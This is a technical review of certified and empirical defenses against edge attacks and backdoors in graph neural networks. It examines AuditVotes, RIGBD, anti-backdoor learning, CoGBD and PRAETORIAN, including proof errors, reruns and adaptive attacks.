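*AuditVotes* reports a gain of more than 400% on Cora-ML, over a baseline no better than guessing among seven classes. At these settings, a noisy copy of Cora-ML contains about 3,200 real edges and 790,000 false ones, so an ordinary GNN unsurprisingly fails.

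The repaired graph also differs from the original. In the original Cora-ML, about 85% of edges join papers of the same class. The noise lowers this share to 17%, and SimAug raises it to 92%. SimAug seems to build a new graph that mostly links papers with similar features.

If so, the classifier may depend very little on the real edges. On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy was identical for 0, 5, 10 and 20 added edges, as it would be for an edge-blind network. The edge-blind network that Gosch and colleagues tested on Cora-ML was 74% accurate, compared with 71.2% here, although the experiments aren't directly comparable. *AuditVotes* clearly improves on SparseSmooth, but these results don't show that it makes good use of the graph.

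Edges can contribute more to predictions when the noise is lighter. When the defender only deletes edges, with $p_- = 0.8$, SimAug raised certified accuracy against 20 deleted edges on Cora-ML from 48.8% to 61.4%. Clean accuracy was 79.3%.

### An error in the confidence filter's proof

The rewiring step does not affect the proof, because the defender can treat the rewiring and the GNN as one base classifier. The confidence filter needs a new proof, and the one in *AuditVotes* does not hold. That proof uses each label's share of the votes that remain after filtering, but calculates the effect of an attack as if no votes had been discarded.

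Suppose, for example, that the attacker adds one edge, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are 0.2 and 0.6 as before. The GNN votes for the wrong label with high confidence whenever this edge appears in a copy. When the edge is absent, it votes for the right label, but only 60% of those votes are confident enough to pass the filter.

| Out of 100 copies | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Copies without the edge | 80 | 60 |
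| Votes for the right label | 48 | 36 |
| Votes for the wrong label | 20 | 40 |
| Discarded votes | 32 | 24 |

Before the attack, the right label has 71% of the remaining votes, and the published condition certifies it against one added edge. But after the attack, the wrong label wins by 40 votes to 36. The defender can fix this by computing the shares out of all 100 copies. The right label then has 48% before the attack and the wrong label 20%, so the certificate correctly fails.

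The error has little effect on the results for added edges, where the filter changed SimAug's certified accuracy by less than two percentage points. It matters more for deleted edges. Without rewiring, the filter raised certified accuracy on Cora-ML from 48.8% to 57.3% for 20 deletions, but that gain has no valid proof.

### Whether these improvements cover backdoors

*AuditVotes* defends against attackers who change the graph after training. Its certificate for rewired graphs is a fixed-model certificate, so it would also hold for a backdoored GNN, but it covers only changes to edges between existing nodes. A certificate for twenty added edges covers a trigger that fully connects six existing nodes, provided that the trigger deletes no edges. It does not cover Dai and colleagues' attack, which adds nodes. Nor does it cover changes to features, which could do more damage than usual because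 the rewiring depends on features.

The experiments used test-time attacks such as Nettack, which changes edges to make a GNN misclassify a chosen node, and did not include a backdoor. With five changed edges per node on Cora-ML, the defense with SimAug classified 97% of 30 target nodes correctly, compared with 15% for an ordinary graph convolutional network. It is hard to say how well the defense would work on a network that had learned to respond to a trigger.

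Rewiring also works with hash voting, where each part is missing most of its edges. When *AuditVotes* added SimAug to GNNCert on Cora-ML, clean accuracy rose from 70.0% to 75.1% and certified accuracy from 65.5% to 75.0%. This guarantee is deterministic but covers only test-time changes.

The 2026 method of Gosch and colleagues also adds edges to make up for missing ones, but its guarantee also covers poisoned training data. It can therefore cover a backdoor that changes only labels and edges between existing nodes, although PubMed was the only dataset where it gave useful results against both kinds of change together.

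## RIGBD: finding poisoned nodes by randomly dropping edges

None of these certificates covers Dai and colleagues' attack, which attaches trigger nodes to target nodes and relabels the targets. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduces RIGBD, an uncertified defense against this kind of attack. RIGBD searches the training graph for poisoned nodes and then trains a new network to resist the trigger.

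RIGBD works because the prediction for a poisoned node depends on very few edges. Suppose an attacker attaches a trigger to a biology paper in a citation graph and relabels the paper "physics". The backdoored network predicts "physics" because of the trigger, so cutting the edge to the trigger should change the prediction. Cutting one edge of a clean paper usually changes little, because its other neighbors support the same label.

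RIGBD drops many edges at once, at random, instead of removing each edge in turn to see which predictions change. Removing edges one at a time is slow on large graphs, taking 43 seconds on OGB-arxiv compared with 0.09 seconds for RIGBD. It also fails when two edges join the trigger to its target, because one of them always remains.

### Scoring the nodes

The defender first trains a GNN on the poisoned graph in the usual way, so this network has the backdoor. The search then works as follows:

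1. Record the class probabilities $\mathbf{p}_i$ that the network gives each labeled node $i$.
2. Delete each edge of the graph with probability $\beta$ and run the same network again, without retraining. Call the new probabilities $\mathbf{p}_i^k$.
3. Repeat the second step $K$ times with fresh random deletions.
4. Add up how far the predictions moved:

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathbf{p}_i,\, \mathbf{p}_i^k\right)$$

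KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Zhang and colleagues call $s(i)$ the prediction variance and use $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$ by default.

The network that RIGBD uses to find poisoned nodes leaves out each node's own features when it averages over neighbors. If they were included, dropping edges would give them more weight, which could change the predictions for clean nodes too. For a node with ten neighbors, its own features would go from 9% of the average to about 17% after half the edges were dropped. If a random draw deletes all of a node's edges, RIGBD restores them all for that draw.

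### A node with ten neighbors

Suppose a poisoned node has ten neighbors, one of which is a trigger node. The trigger contributes a tenth of the average the network computes. With $\beta = 0.5$, half of the draws delete the trigger edge, which removes the trigger's contribution. In the other half, the trigger edge survives along with four or five others, and the trigger contributes about a fifth of the average.

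Now suppose there are two classes and the network gives the target label a probability of 99% with the trigger and 5% without it. Each draw that deletes the trigger edge adds

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.9$$

to the score. The other draws add almost nothing, since the network was already nearly certain. About 10 of the 20 draws delete the edge, so the score is about 29.

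A clean node with ten similar neighbors goes through the same deletions, but any five of its neighbors give roughly the same average. If its top probability is originally 90% and varies between 85% and 94% across draws, each draw adds about 0.01 to the score, which totals about 0.2.

The gap shrinks if several edges connect the trigger to its target node. In the next table, we assume that one surviving trigger edge is enough to keep the target label.

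| Edges to the trigger | Share of draws that delete them all | Approximate score after 20 draws | Chance that no draw deletes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29 | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 7 | 7% |
| 5 | 3% | 2 | 53% |

A higher drop rate helps here. At $\beta = 0.7$, 34% of draws delete all three edges of a three-edge trigger. But clean nodes also lose more neighbors, so their scores rise too.

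### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues support the method with three theorems. They assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its class, that the features are independent of one another, and that no feature exceeds a fixed size $B$.

The first theorem states that, for clean nodes, random dropping leaves the expected result of one averaging step unchanged, whatever the drop rate. This is plausible because every neighbor is equally likely to survive. But the expected result is also unchanged for a poisoned node, so the theorem doesn't distinguish the two kinds of node. In the example, the trigger's share is zero in half of the draws and a fifth in the other half, so it is still a tenth on average.

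The second theorem limits how far a clean node's average can stray from its expected value in a single draw. The chance of a distance of $t$ or more is at most

$$2M \exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $d$ is the number of neighbors left after the draw and $\rho$ is the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The limit shrinks as $d$ grows, so nodes with many neighbors should be more stable.

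However, the bound is too loose to be useful. OGB-arxiv has 128 features. If $B$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and five neighbors remain, the bound falls below 1 only for distances above 16.9, but no feature vector can be longer than 11.3. Guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of a distance of 1 or more would take about 2,200 neighbors.

The third theorem shows only that random dropping removes a single trigger edge in $K\beta$ of the $K$ draws on average, or 10 of 20 at the default settings. Zhang and colleagues rely on experiments to show that removing the edge changes the prediction. In those experiments, deleting trigger edges usually moved predictions much more than deleting clean ones.

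RIGBD's theorems are not a certificate, although the paper describes the method as "theoretically guaranteed". They concern only averages inside the first network and, unlike the proof of the node-pair certificate, rely on assumptions about features that an attacker need not satisfy. They don't limit how many poisoned nodes the search can miss, and they don't cover the second training run, which produces the final network.

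### Choosing the nodes and retraining

RIGBD turns the scores into a list of suspected nodes without being given the target label or the number of poisoned nodes. It sorts the labeled nodes from highest score to lowest and takes the first node's label as the target label. It then goes down the list until it reaches two consecutive nodes with labels other than the target, and flags every node ranked above that pair.

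This rule does little harm on a clean graph. If there are seven equally common classes and the scores are unrelated to class, it flags between one and two nodes on average. In tests on six clean graphs, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The rule also depends heavily on the nodes with the highest scores. If the top node is a clean node of another class, RIGBD picks the wrong target label. If the top node is poisoned but the next two are clean nodes of other classes, RIGBD flags only one node. An attacker who uses two target labels could also end the search early, since two nodes with the second label might appear in a row.

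The defender then trains a new network from scratch to minimize

$$\sum_{i \in \text{flagged}} \log f(i)_{y_t} \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{other labeled nodes}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(j),\, y_j\big)$$

Here $f(i)_{y_t}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the target label $y_t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss. The first sum lowers this probability for flagged nodes while their triggers are still attached, which trains the network against predicting $y_t$ when the trigger is present.

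Deleting the flagged nodes would not be enough, because some triggers also work on clean models. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DPGBA, their group's earlier attack, whose trigger nodes imitate typical nodes. They removed all the triggers from the training graph, trained a network and attached triggers to test nodes. The attack still succeeded 35% of the time on Cora and 5% on OGB-arxiv, about twice the rates expected from picking classes at random.

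The loss penalizes the wrong label on flagged nodes but can't reward the right one, because the defender never learns those nodes' true labels. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes RIGBD for this. Suppose an attacker wants a triggered biology paper to be labeled "physics". If the network labels it "chemistry", the attack has failed by the usual measure, but the prediction is still wrong. Liu, Huang and colleagues propose also measuring how often a defense restores the prediction from before the attack.

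### Results in the original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks with triggers of up to three nodes: GTA, UGBA (Dai and colleagues' attack) and DPGBA. They trained on 80% of each graph, attached triggers to half of the remaining nodes and measured clean accuracy on the other half. The table gives the results for DPGBA. The two earlier defenses they tried, pruning and outlier removal, failed to stop it. Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned nodes that RIGBD flags. All values except the node counts are percentages.

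| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 97.7 → 0.0 | 83.3 → 85.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Citeseer | 80 | 100 → 0.3 | 74.1 → 73.8 | 100 | 97 |
| PubMed | 160 | 98.6 → 0.0 | 85.2 → 84.6 | 91 | 85 |
| Physics (co-authors) | 160 | 100 → 0.2 | 95.6 → 95.8 | 99 | 97 |
| Flickr (images) | 160 | 90.8 → 0.0 | 44.9 → 43.8 | 100 | 98 |
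| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 95.6 → 0.0 | 65.7 → 65.2 | 94 | 91 |

The other two attacks did no better, and no success rate exceeded 0.34%. Voting over randomly thinned graphs was a much weaker defense. With a drop rate of 80%, DPGBA still had a success rate of 36% on Cora, and clean accuracy fell to 66%.

The lowest recall was 69.5%, for GTA on Flickr, yet that attack's success rate still fell to zero. The tests of the drop rate, which used DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, included a more extreme case. With $\beta = 0.1$ and only two draws, RIGBD flagged 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. The third theorem's reasoning predicts about this result, since two such draws delete a given edge at least once 19% of the time. Retraining still lowered attack success to 1.9%, whereas attack success stayed at about 80% when Zhang and colleagues instead deleted the flagged nodes and trained normally.

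A few examples are probably enough because the triggers are so similar. Liu and colleagues compared the trigger nodes connected to target nodes on Cora. For GTA and DPGBA, almost all of them had nearly the same features, although both attacks are supposed to design a separate trigger for each target. A network that learns to resist one of these triggers therefore resists most of them. If the triggers varied more, missing some poisoned nodes might do more harm.

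Recall rose as the drop rate went from 0.1 to 0.7, then fell slightly at 0.9. The rule that restores a node's edges when all of them are dropped may partly explain the fall. At a drop rate of 0.9, a node with five neighbors, one of which is the trigger, loses all its edges in 59% of draws, and the rule then restores the trigger along with the rest. Only 31% of draws remove the trigger but keep another neighbor, compared with 53% at 0.7.

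RIGBD also worked on OGB-arxiv against DPGBA triggers connected to the target by two edges, where removing edges one at a time failed. Against one-node UGBA triggers on four datasets, it lowered the attack success rate from 85–95% to below 0.5%.

### What later papers found

Three later papers reran RIGBD as a baseline for their own defenses. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) proposes RGMoE, a mixture of experts that trains many GNNs and a router to choose which of them to use for each node. Dai also co-wrote the RIGBD paper. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) introduces CoGBD, and Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce PRAETORIAN.

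The table shows attack success under RIGBD, in percent.

| Attack and dataset | Original paper | RGMoE paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 0.0 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 57.7 |
| GTA, PubMed | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 77.9 |
| GTA, Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| UGBA, Cora | 0.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 92.5 |
| UGBA, PubMed | 0.0 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 95.5 |
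| UGBA, Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA, Cora | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 75.5 |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 95.9 |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 85.7 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 61.5 |

The first two reruns mostly confirm that RIGBD works against attached triggers, though not as perfectly as in the original paper. The third is far less favorable: Yang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 55% with RIGBD, compared with 85% without a defense, when they included the basic subgraph attack.

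They suggest two reasons. One is that RIGBD needs many poisoned nodes. They poisoned only 10 nodes on Cora and 40 on PubMed, a quarter of the original numbers. In one test with UGBA, attack success under RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4% when they reduced the poisoned nodes from 40 to 10, but they also changed a pruning threshold in the same step. In a test in the original paper with 10 DPGBA triggers on Cora, RIGBD reduced attack success to 0.05%, so the small number of poisoned nodes can't be the whole explanation.

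The other suggested reason is that dense triggers have spare edges. In Yang and colleagues' version of DPGBA, the attack learned to attach its trigger by three edges on OGB-arxiv, which would cut the score to about a quarter of its one-edge value. That fits the attack's 61.5% success rate on that dataset. But on Cora, the same attack used one edge and still succeeded 75.5% of the time. The result for GTA on OGB-arxiv is even harder to explain. Yang and colleagues describe its triggers as single nodes, and they poisoned 565 targets, as many as in the original paper. RIGBD should do well in this case, yet the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues also found RIGBD weak against GTA on this dataset.

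RIGBD's rule for choosing suspects could explain some of these failures. One clean node with an unusually high score is enough to give RIGBD the wrong target label, and this is more likely when there are few poisoned nodes. In Yang and colleagues' tests on PubMed, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks still succeeded more than 75% of the time. We would expect this if RIGBD were training the network against correct labels, but their main results don't include the nodes it flagged, so this explanation remains a guess.

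The printed equations could also mislead someone who reimplements the method. They describe a two-layer network that ignores each node's own features, so information travels exactly two steps. Because a lone trigger node is one step from its target, its features would never reach the target, and the search could not detect their effect. Zhang and colleagues flagged between 84% and 99% of the targets of one-node triggers, so their code probably differs from the equations.

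### Triggers and nodes that edge dropping misses

RIGBD's clearest failure is against SPEAR, an attack that hides its trigger in the target node's own features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that SPEAR still succeeded 62% of the time on Cora under RIGBD, 90% on PubMed, 97% on OGB-arxiv and almost 100% on Flickr. Deleting edges changed the predictions of poisoned nodes no more than those of clean ones. In RIGBD's search network, a node's own features return to it through all its neighbors, so removing half the edges leaves most of the signal in place.

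Zhang and colleagues leave such attacks aside, arguing that on a social network it is more practical to create fake accounts and link them to a user than to change the user's own attributes. That is reasonable for attacks on other people's accounts, but a spammer can easily edit his own profile.

Clean-label poisoning should also be hard for RIGBD to find, even when the trigger consists of new nodes. If the attacker attaches triggers only to physics papers and the target label is "physics", deleting the trigger leaves a paper that the network would probably still call "physics", so the paper's score stays low. Yang and colleagues observed a similar effect with PRAETORIAN, which masks nodes instead of deleting edges. Masking a trigger changed the prediction only modestly when the target node already belonged to the target class. RIGBD is presented as a defense against dirty-label attacks,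 so this case is outside its claimed scope.

RIGBD gave clean nodes with few neighbors lower scores than poisoned nodes, even though losing one of two neighbors changes the average a lot and could make a clean node look suspicious. After ten draws on Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbors scored 0.5 to 0.7, while poisoned nodes scored 12.7. The gap was narrower on Texas, a small graph of web pages in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. Clean nodes there scored up to 1.5 and poisoned nodes 4.1. In a test with DPGBA on Texas, only 70% of the nodes that RIGBD flagged were poisoned, but attack success still fell from 93% to 4%.

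Poisoned nodes with few neighbors may be the greater risk. If an attacker attaches a trigger by one edge to a node that had no neighbors, that edge is the node's only one. RIGBD restores it whenever a random draw deletes it, so the search never tests the node without its trigger.

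## Down-weighting or unlearning suspect samples during training

RIGBD's final training run teaches the network not to predict the labels given to the flagged nodes, a step called unlearning. An earlier defense for image classifiers also used unlearning, and newer graph defenses combine it with other ways of choosing suspect samples.

### Anti-backdoor learning for images

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a network learns poisoned images much faster than clean ones. The network needs many features to recognize a cat, but it can fit every poisoned image using a single sticker. The loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label, therefore drops sooner for poisoned images.

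The defense has two stages. In the first, the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed threshold. While $\ell_i$ is above $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Once it falls below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images end up hovering around the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to drop well below it. The defender then isolates the small share of images with the lowest loss.

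In the second stage, the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{i \in D_b} \ell_i$$

where $D_b$ is the isolated set and $D_c$ is everything else. The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated images. A false alarm does more harm here than in a defense that simply deletes suspects, because the network learns to avoid a correct label. The second term also has no lower limit, so it can dominate training unless the defender gives it a small weight or stops early.

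### The same method on graphs

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* includes anti-backdoor learning as a baseline for node classification. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded, in percent. Without a defense, every rate was above 92%.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 31.4 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 45.2 |
| UGBA | 55.1 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 79.1 |
| DPGBA | 96.9 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 50.7 |
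| SPEAR | 97.1 | 93.1 | 20.0 | 95.1 |

The average is 59%, and the defense costs about 1.6 percentage points of clean accuracy. It does worst against DPGBA and the feature-based SPEAR.

Even the zeros on Flickr are doubtful, because clean accuracy there was about 41%, and a network that always picks the most common class seems to score about 40.3%. A network that nearly always picks that class would rarely output the target label, whether or not it had learned a backdoor. The 20.0% for SPEAR is an average over five runs, so it may well come from one run in which the attack always succeeded and four in which it never did.

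Early loss is a poor signal of poisoning on graphs, probably in part because many clean nodes are also easy to learn. If a physics paper mostly cites other physics papers, averaging over its neighbors gives features typical of physics, and its loss drops within the first few training steps. Poisoned nodes may even take longer to learn, because a biology paper falsely labeled "physics" still receives biology features from its real neighbors.

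In a two-layer network, message passing also carries some of the trigger's features to the poisoned node's neighbors, so the poisoned example isn't fully separate from the clean ones.

The small number of poisoned nodes makes mistakes more likely. Yang and colleagues poison only ten nodes in their Cora experiments. If thirty easy clean nodes have a lower loss than those ten, a defender who isolates the thirty nodes with the lowest loss unlearns only correct labels.

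The reported results don't include how many of the isolated nodes were poisoned, so they don't show which of these problems matters most. In an appendix on image defenses, Yang and colleagues add two general arguments. People can often spot a mislabeled image, but they can rarely tell a node's true class from its links and features. Graph triggers also vary more than image triggers, since they can have any size or shape and appear anywhere in the graph. The appendix gives no test results for image defenses.

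### CoGBD: comparing nodes with their neighbors

CoGBD, the defense from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, looks for nodes whose features don't fit their neighborhood. An attached trigger changes a node's neighbors and a feature trigger changes the node's own features, so either should make the node less similar to its neighborhood.

On OGB-arxiv, the average cosine similarity between a clean node's features and those of its neighborhood was 0.83 or 0.81, depending on the attack. For poisoned nodes it was 0.71 under UGBA, 0.58 under GTA and 0.09 under SPEAR. The gap was much smaller on Flickr, where SPEAR's poisoned nodes averaged 0.31 and clean nodes averaged 0.32.

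The paper also presents a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers this similarity, but the measured similarities are better evidence because the proof assumes most of its conclusion. For attached triggers, it assumes that the attack reduces the similarity by some positive amount. Even if that holds, an attacker could poison nodes that were already unusually similar to their neighbors, so that they remain above the clean average after the attack.

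CoGBD finds and handles suspects as follows:

1. Train a network on the poisoned graph to compress each node's information and reconstruct two things from it: the node's features $\mathbf{x}_i$ and the combined features of its neighbors, $\mathbf{m}_i$.
2. Give each node the error
$$e_i = \|\mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{m}_i - \hat{\mathbf{m}}_i\|^2 + \beta\|\mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{m}}_i\|^2$$
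where hats mark reconstructions.
3. Flag the nodes with the largest errors, 3% of the graph by default.
4. Treat flagged nodes without labels as trigger nodes and cut all their edges. Treat flagged nodes with labels as poisoned nodes, but leave them in the graph.
5. Train a new GNN with the soft weights described below.

The third term of the error compares a node directly with its reconstructed neighborhood. All three terms matter, at least on OGB-arxiv. Without the third term, the DPGBA attack succeeded 79% of the time and UGBA 54%. SPEAR's success rate stayed below 1% whichever term the researchers removed.

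The printed formula for $\mathbf{m}_i$ sums the neighbors' features, but the paper's running-time analysis assumes an average. With a sum, a clean node with hundreds of neighbors might have a large error just because its $\mathbf{m}_i$ is large.

### Soft weights

A hard split treats a node just above the cutoff very differently from one just below it. CoGBD instead computes a suspicion score for every node,

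$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{e_i - \mu}{\tau\, d}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the score rises. The weights are

$$w_i^L = (1-s_i)^a, \qquad w_i^S = s_i^{\,b}$$

and the new GNN minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in L} w_i^L\,\ell_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in S} w_i^S\,\ell_i$$

Here $S$ contains the flagged labeled nodes, $L$ contains the labeled nodes used for ordinary training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of unlearning. The next table gives the weights for $\tau = 0.5$ and $a = b = 1$.

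| Reconstruction error | Suspicion $s_i$ | Weight in ordinary training | Weight in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Three standard deviations above average | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

A poisoned node that escapes flagging therefore has little influence if its error is still well above average. A clean node that barely reaches the cutoff gets a somewhat smaller push in the wrong direction than an extreme outlier.

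The paper prints the score with a minus sign in front of the fraction. This sign would reverse the table, giving the most suspicious nodes almost full weight in ordinary training and almost none in unlearning. The text describes a larger $s_i$ as more suspicious, so the minus sign must be a misprint if the experiments followed the text.

### CoGBD's results and false alarms

Across the four attacks and four datasets, CoGBD lowered average attack success from 98% to 0.8%. The highest rate with CoGBD was 7.3%, for SPEAR on PubMed. Average clean accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the backdoored network, and almost the same as that of a GNN trained on clean data. CoGBD was the only defense in this comparison that stopped SPEAR on all four datasets.

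The results also held when the researchers varied the size of the attack on OGB-arxiv. With 113 to 1,017 poisoned nodes, no attack succeeded more than 6.1% of the time, and with triggers of one to five nodes (or feature dimensions, for SPEAR), none exceeded 5.2%.

Clean accuracy on Flickr was exactly 40.35% under all four attacks when the final network was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbor. The network was probably giving every node the same label, so the zero attack success in these tests is less meaningful.

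CoGBD flags a fixed share of the graph, so false alarms are unavoidable. On OGB-arxiv, it flags 3% of the nodes, which is more than 4,000, but the attached-trigger attacks poison 565 nodes and add 1,695 trigger nodes, so at least 40% of the flagged nodes must be clean. Under SPEAR, which adds no nodes, at least 86% must be clean.

The soft weights prevent most of the damage to clean accuracy. With equal weights for all suspects, clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv was 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points lower, while attack success stayed below 5%. On clean graphs, CoGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The paper attributes this small drop to nearly uniform weights, on the grounds that clean nodes have similar errors. But the formula divides by the standard deviation of the errors, so the weights vary widely even when the errors are similar. A better explanation may be that networks can learn a class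 well without every label.

Flagging more nodes can make the defense worse. Raising the limit on flagged nodes from 3% to 10% increased GTA's success rate from zero to 24% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 points. A low limit is also a problem on small graphs. On Cora, the poisoned and trigger nodes together make up more than 5% of the graph, so a 3% limit can't catch them all. The reported detection rates for UGBA and DPGBA on Cora imply more than 100 correctly flagged nodes, but 3% of the graph is at most about 85, so those tests presumably used a higher limit.

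The defender must also choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each from nine values. CoGBD stopped DPGBA reliably only when $\beta$ was above 2. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the values by measuring attack success, and the paper offers no other rule.

### PRAETORIAN: hiding one node at a time

PRAETORIAN, from Yang and colleagues, also uses reconstruction but treats a low error as suspicious. Unlike CoGBD, which checks whether a node fits its surroundings, PRAETORIAN hides the node's features and measures how well the surroundings predict them. Trigger nodes can be very predictable, because the attacker repeats similar patterns throughout the graph and the other nodes in a trigger reveal what the hidden one looks like.

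The defender computes two scores for each node:

- **Internal correlation.** A network learns to fill in hidden features from the rest of the graph. If the cosine similarity between node $i$'s true and reconstructed features is $c_i$, its score is $1/(1-c_i)^3$.
- **External influence.** An ordinary GNN classifies the graph with and without node $i$'s features. The score is the average change in the predictions for that node's neighbors.

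The cube in the first score greatly exaggerates differences. A node with a similarity of 0.5 scores 8, while one with 0.95 scores 8,000.

The two scores detect different triggers. On OGB-arxiv, using internal correlation alone left GTA with a 96% success rate, because a single-node trigger has no other trigger nodes that could reveal its features. Using external influence alone left DPGBA at 93%, because hiding one node of a dense trigger barely changes the prediction when the other nodes still push it toward the target label. With both scores, neither attack succeeded.

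PRAETORIAN passes the combined scores along the edges, so a labeled node attached to a high-scoring trigger also gets a high score. It then ranks the labeled nodes by score and looks for the largest gap within the top 10%. If there is no clear group of outliers, or if no label has at least five nodes above the gap, the defense flags nothing and keeps the normally trained network.

This rule avoids most false alarms. On clean versions of Cora and Flickr, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes in any of five runs. It flagged 2.2 nodes on average on PubMed and 3.2 on OGB-arxiv, and the largest drop in accuracy was 0.22 percentage points. But the five-node minimum may let a very small attack through. In a test with ten poisoned nodes on Cora, raising the minimum to 11 increased average attack success from 0.4% to 46%. Four poisoned nodes would likewise escape the default setting, though a backdoor that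 small might not work well.

The scoring is slow because the defender has to hide each node in turn. It took 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv, compared with 16 seconds for the final training run. A faster version recomputes only the affected neighborhood and cuts detection time to 5% of the original.

### Deleting suspects or unlearning them

PRAETORIAN removes the flagged nodes from the graph and trains on what is left. At the same time, it keeps a copy of the original graph and trains the network to avoid the suspected target label on the flagged nodes there:

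$$\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \ell\big(f(G_F, i),\, y_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{flagged}} \ell\big(f(G_T, i),\, y_t\big)$$

$G_T$ is the poisoned graph, $G_F$ is the graph without the flagged nodes, and $y_t$ is the suspected target label. Unlike RIGBD, PRAETORIAN includes trigger nodes in the second sum as well as poisoned ones.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the second sum contributes. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and the basic subgraph attack.

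| What the defender does with the flagged nodes | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 62.4 | 70.4 | 65.5 |
| Deletes them and unlearns the poisoned nodes | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Deletes them and unlearns both poisoned and trigger nodes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Unlearning makes a large difference, and clean accuracy was 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher with full unlearning than with deletion alone. It is less clear why deletion alone fails. On OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN missed about a tenth of the poisoned nodes on average, which leaves around 50 from which the network can learn the backdoor. But on Cora, in the main experiments, it found every poisoned node and every trigger node for UGBA and DPGBA, so deleting them should leave a clean training graph.

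Even if deletion had no effect on the other two attacks, an average of 62.4% would require UGBA and DPGBA to succeed about half of the time. Their triggers must therefore often fool a network that was hardly trained on them. Earlier tests of RIGBD showed the same for DPGBA, but at a lower rate of 35%. In such cases, unlearning both removes a backdoor and trains the network to resist a pattern that would have fooled it anyway.

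The way researchers measure attack success may add to the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* that some earlier studies attach triggers to many test nodes at once. A test node can then receive signals from its neighbors' triggers as well as its own, which can raise or lower the measured success rate. The tests of CoGBD, PRAETORIAN and RGMoE put triggers on half of the test nodes. Testing one node at a time would show how much of the 62.4% comes from neighbors' triggers.

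In the main experiments, PRAETORIAN's average clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for networks trained on clean graphs. The gap was much larger in one case, GTA on Cora, where accuracy was 76.9% with the defense and 83.6% with clean training data. Most of that loss comes from the attack, since the undefended network reached only 75.9%.

### Attacks designed to beat PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues tested several attackers who knew how the defense works. The strongest had a full copy of the defense, repeatedly ran its detection and retraining steps, and chose the triggers that worked best afterward. This attack never succeeded, but its triggers lowered clean accuracy to 68%. An attacker who knew only the network design succeeded 3% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how good the attacker's search was.

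A simpler attack did better by using a single trigger node, which weakens the internal score, and poisoning only nodes already in the target class, which weakens the external score. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, a version based on DPGBA still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 54% without a defense, and PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect, and with 40, its success rate fell below 1%.

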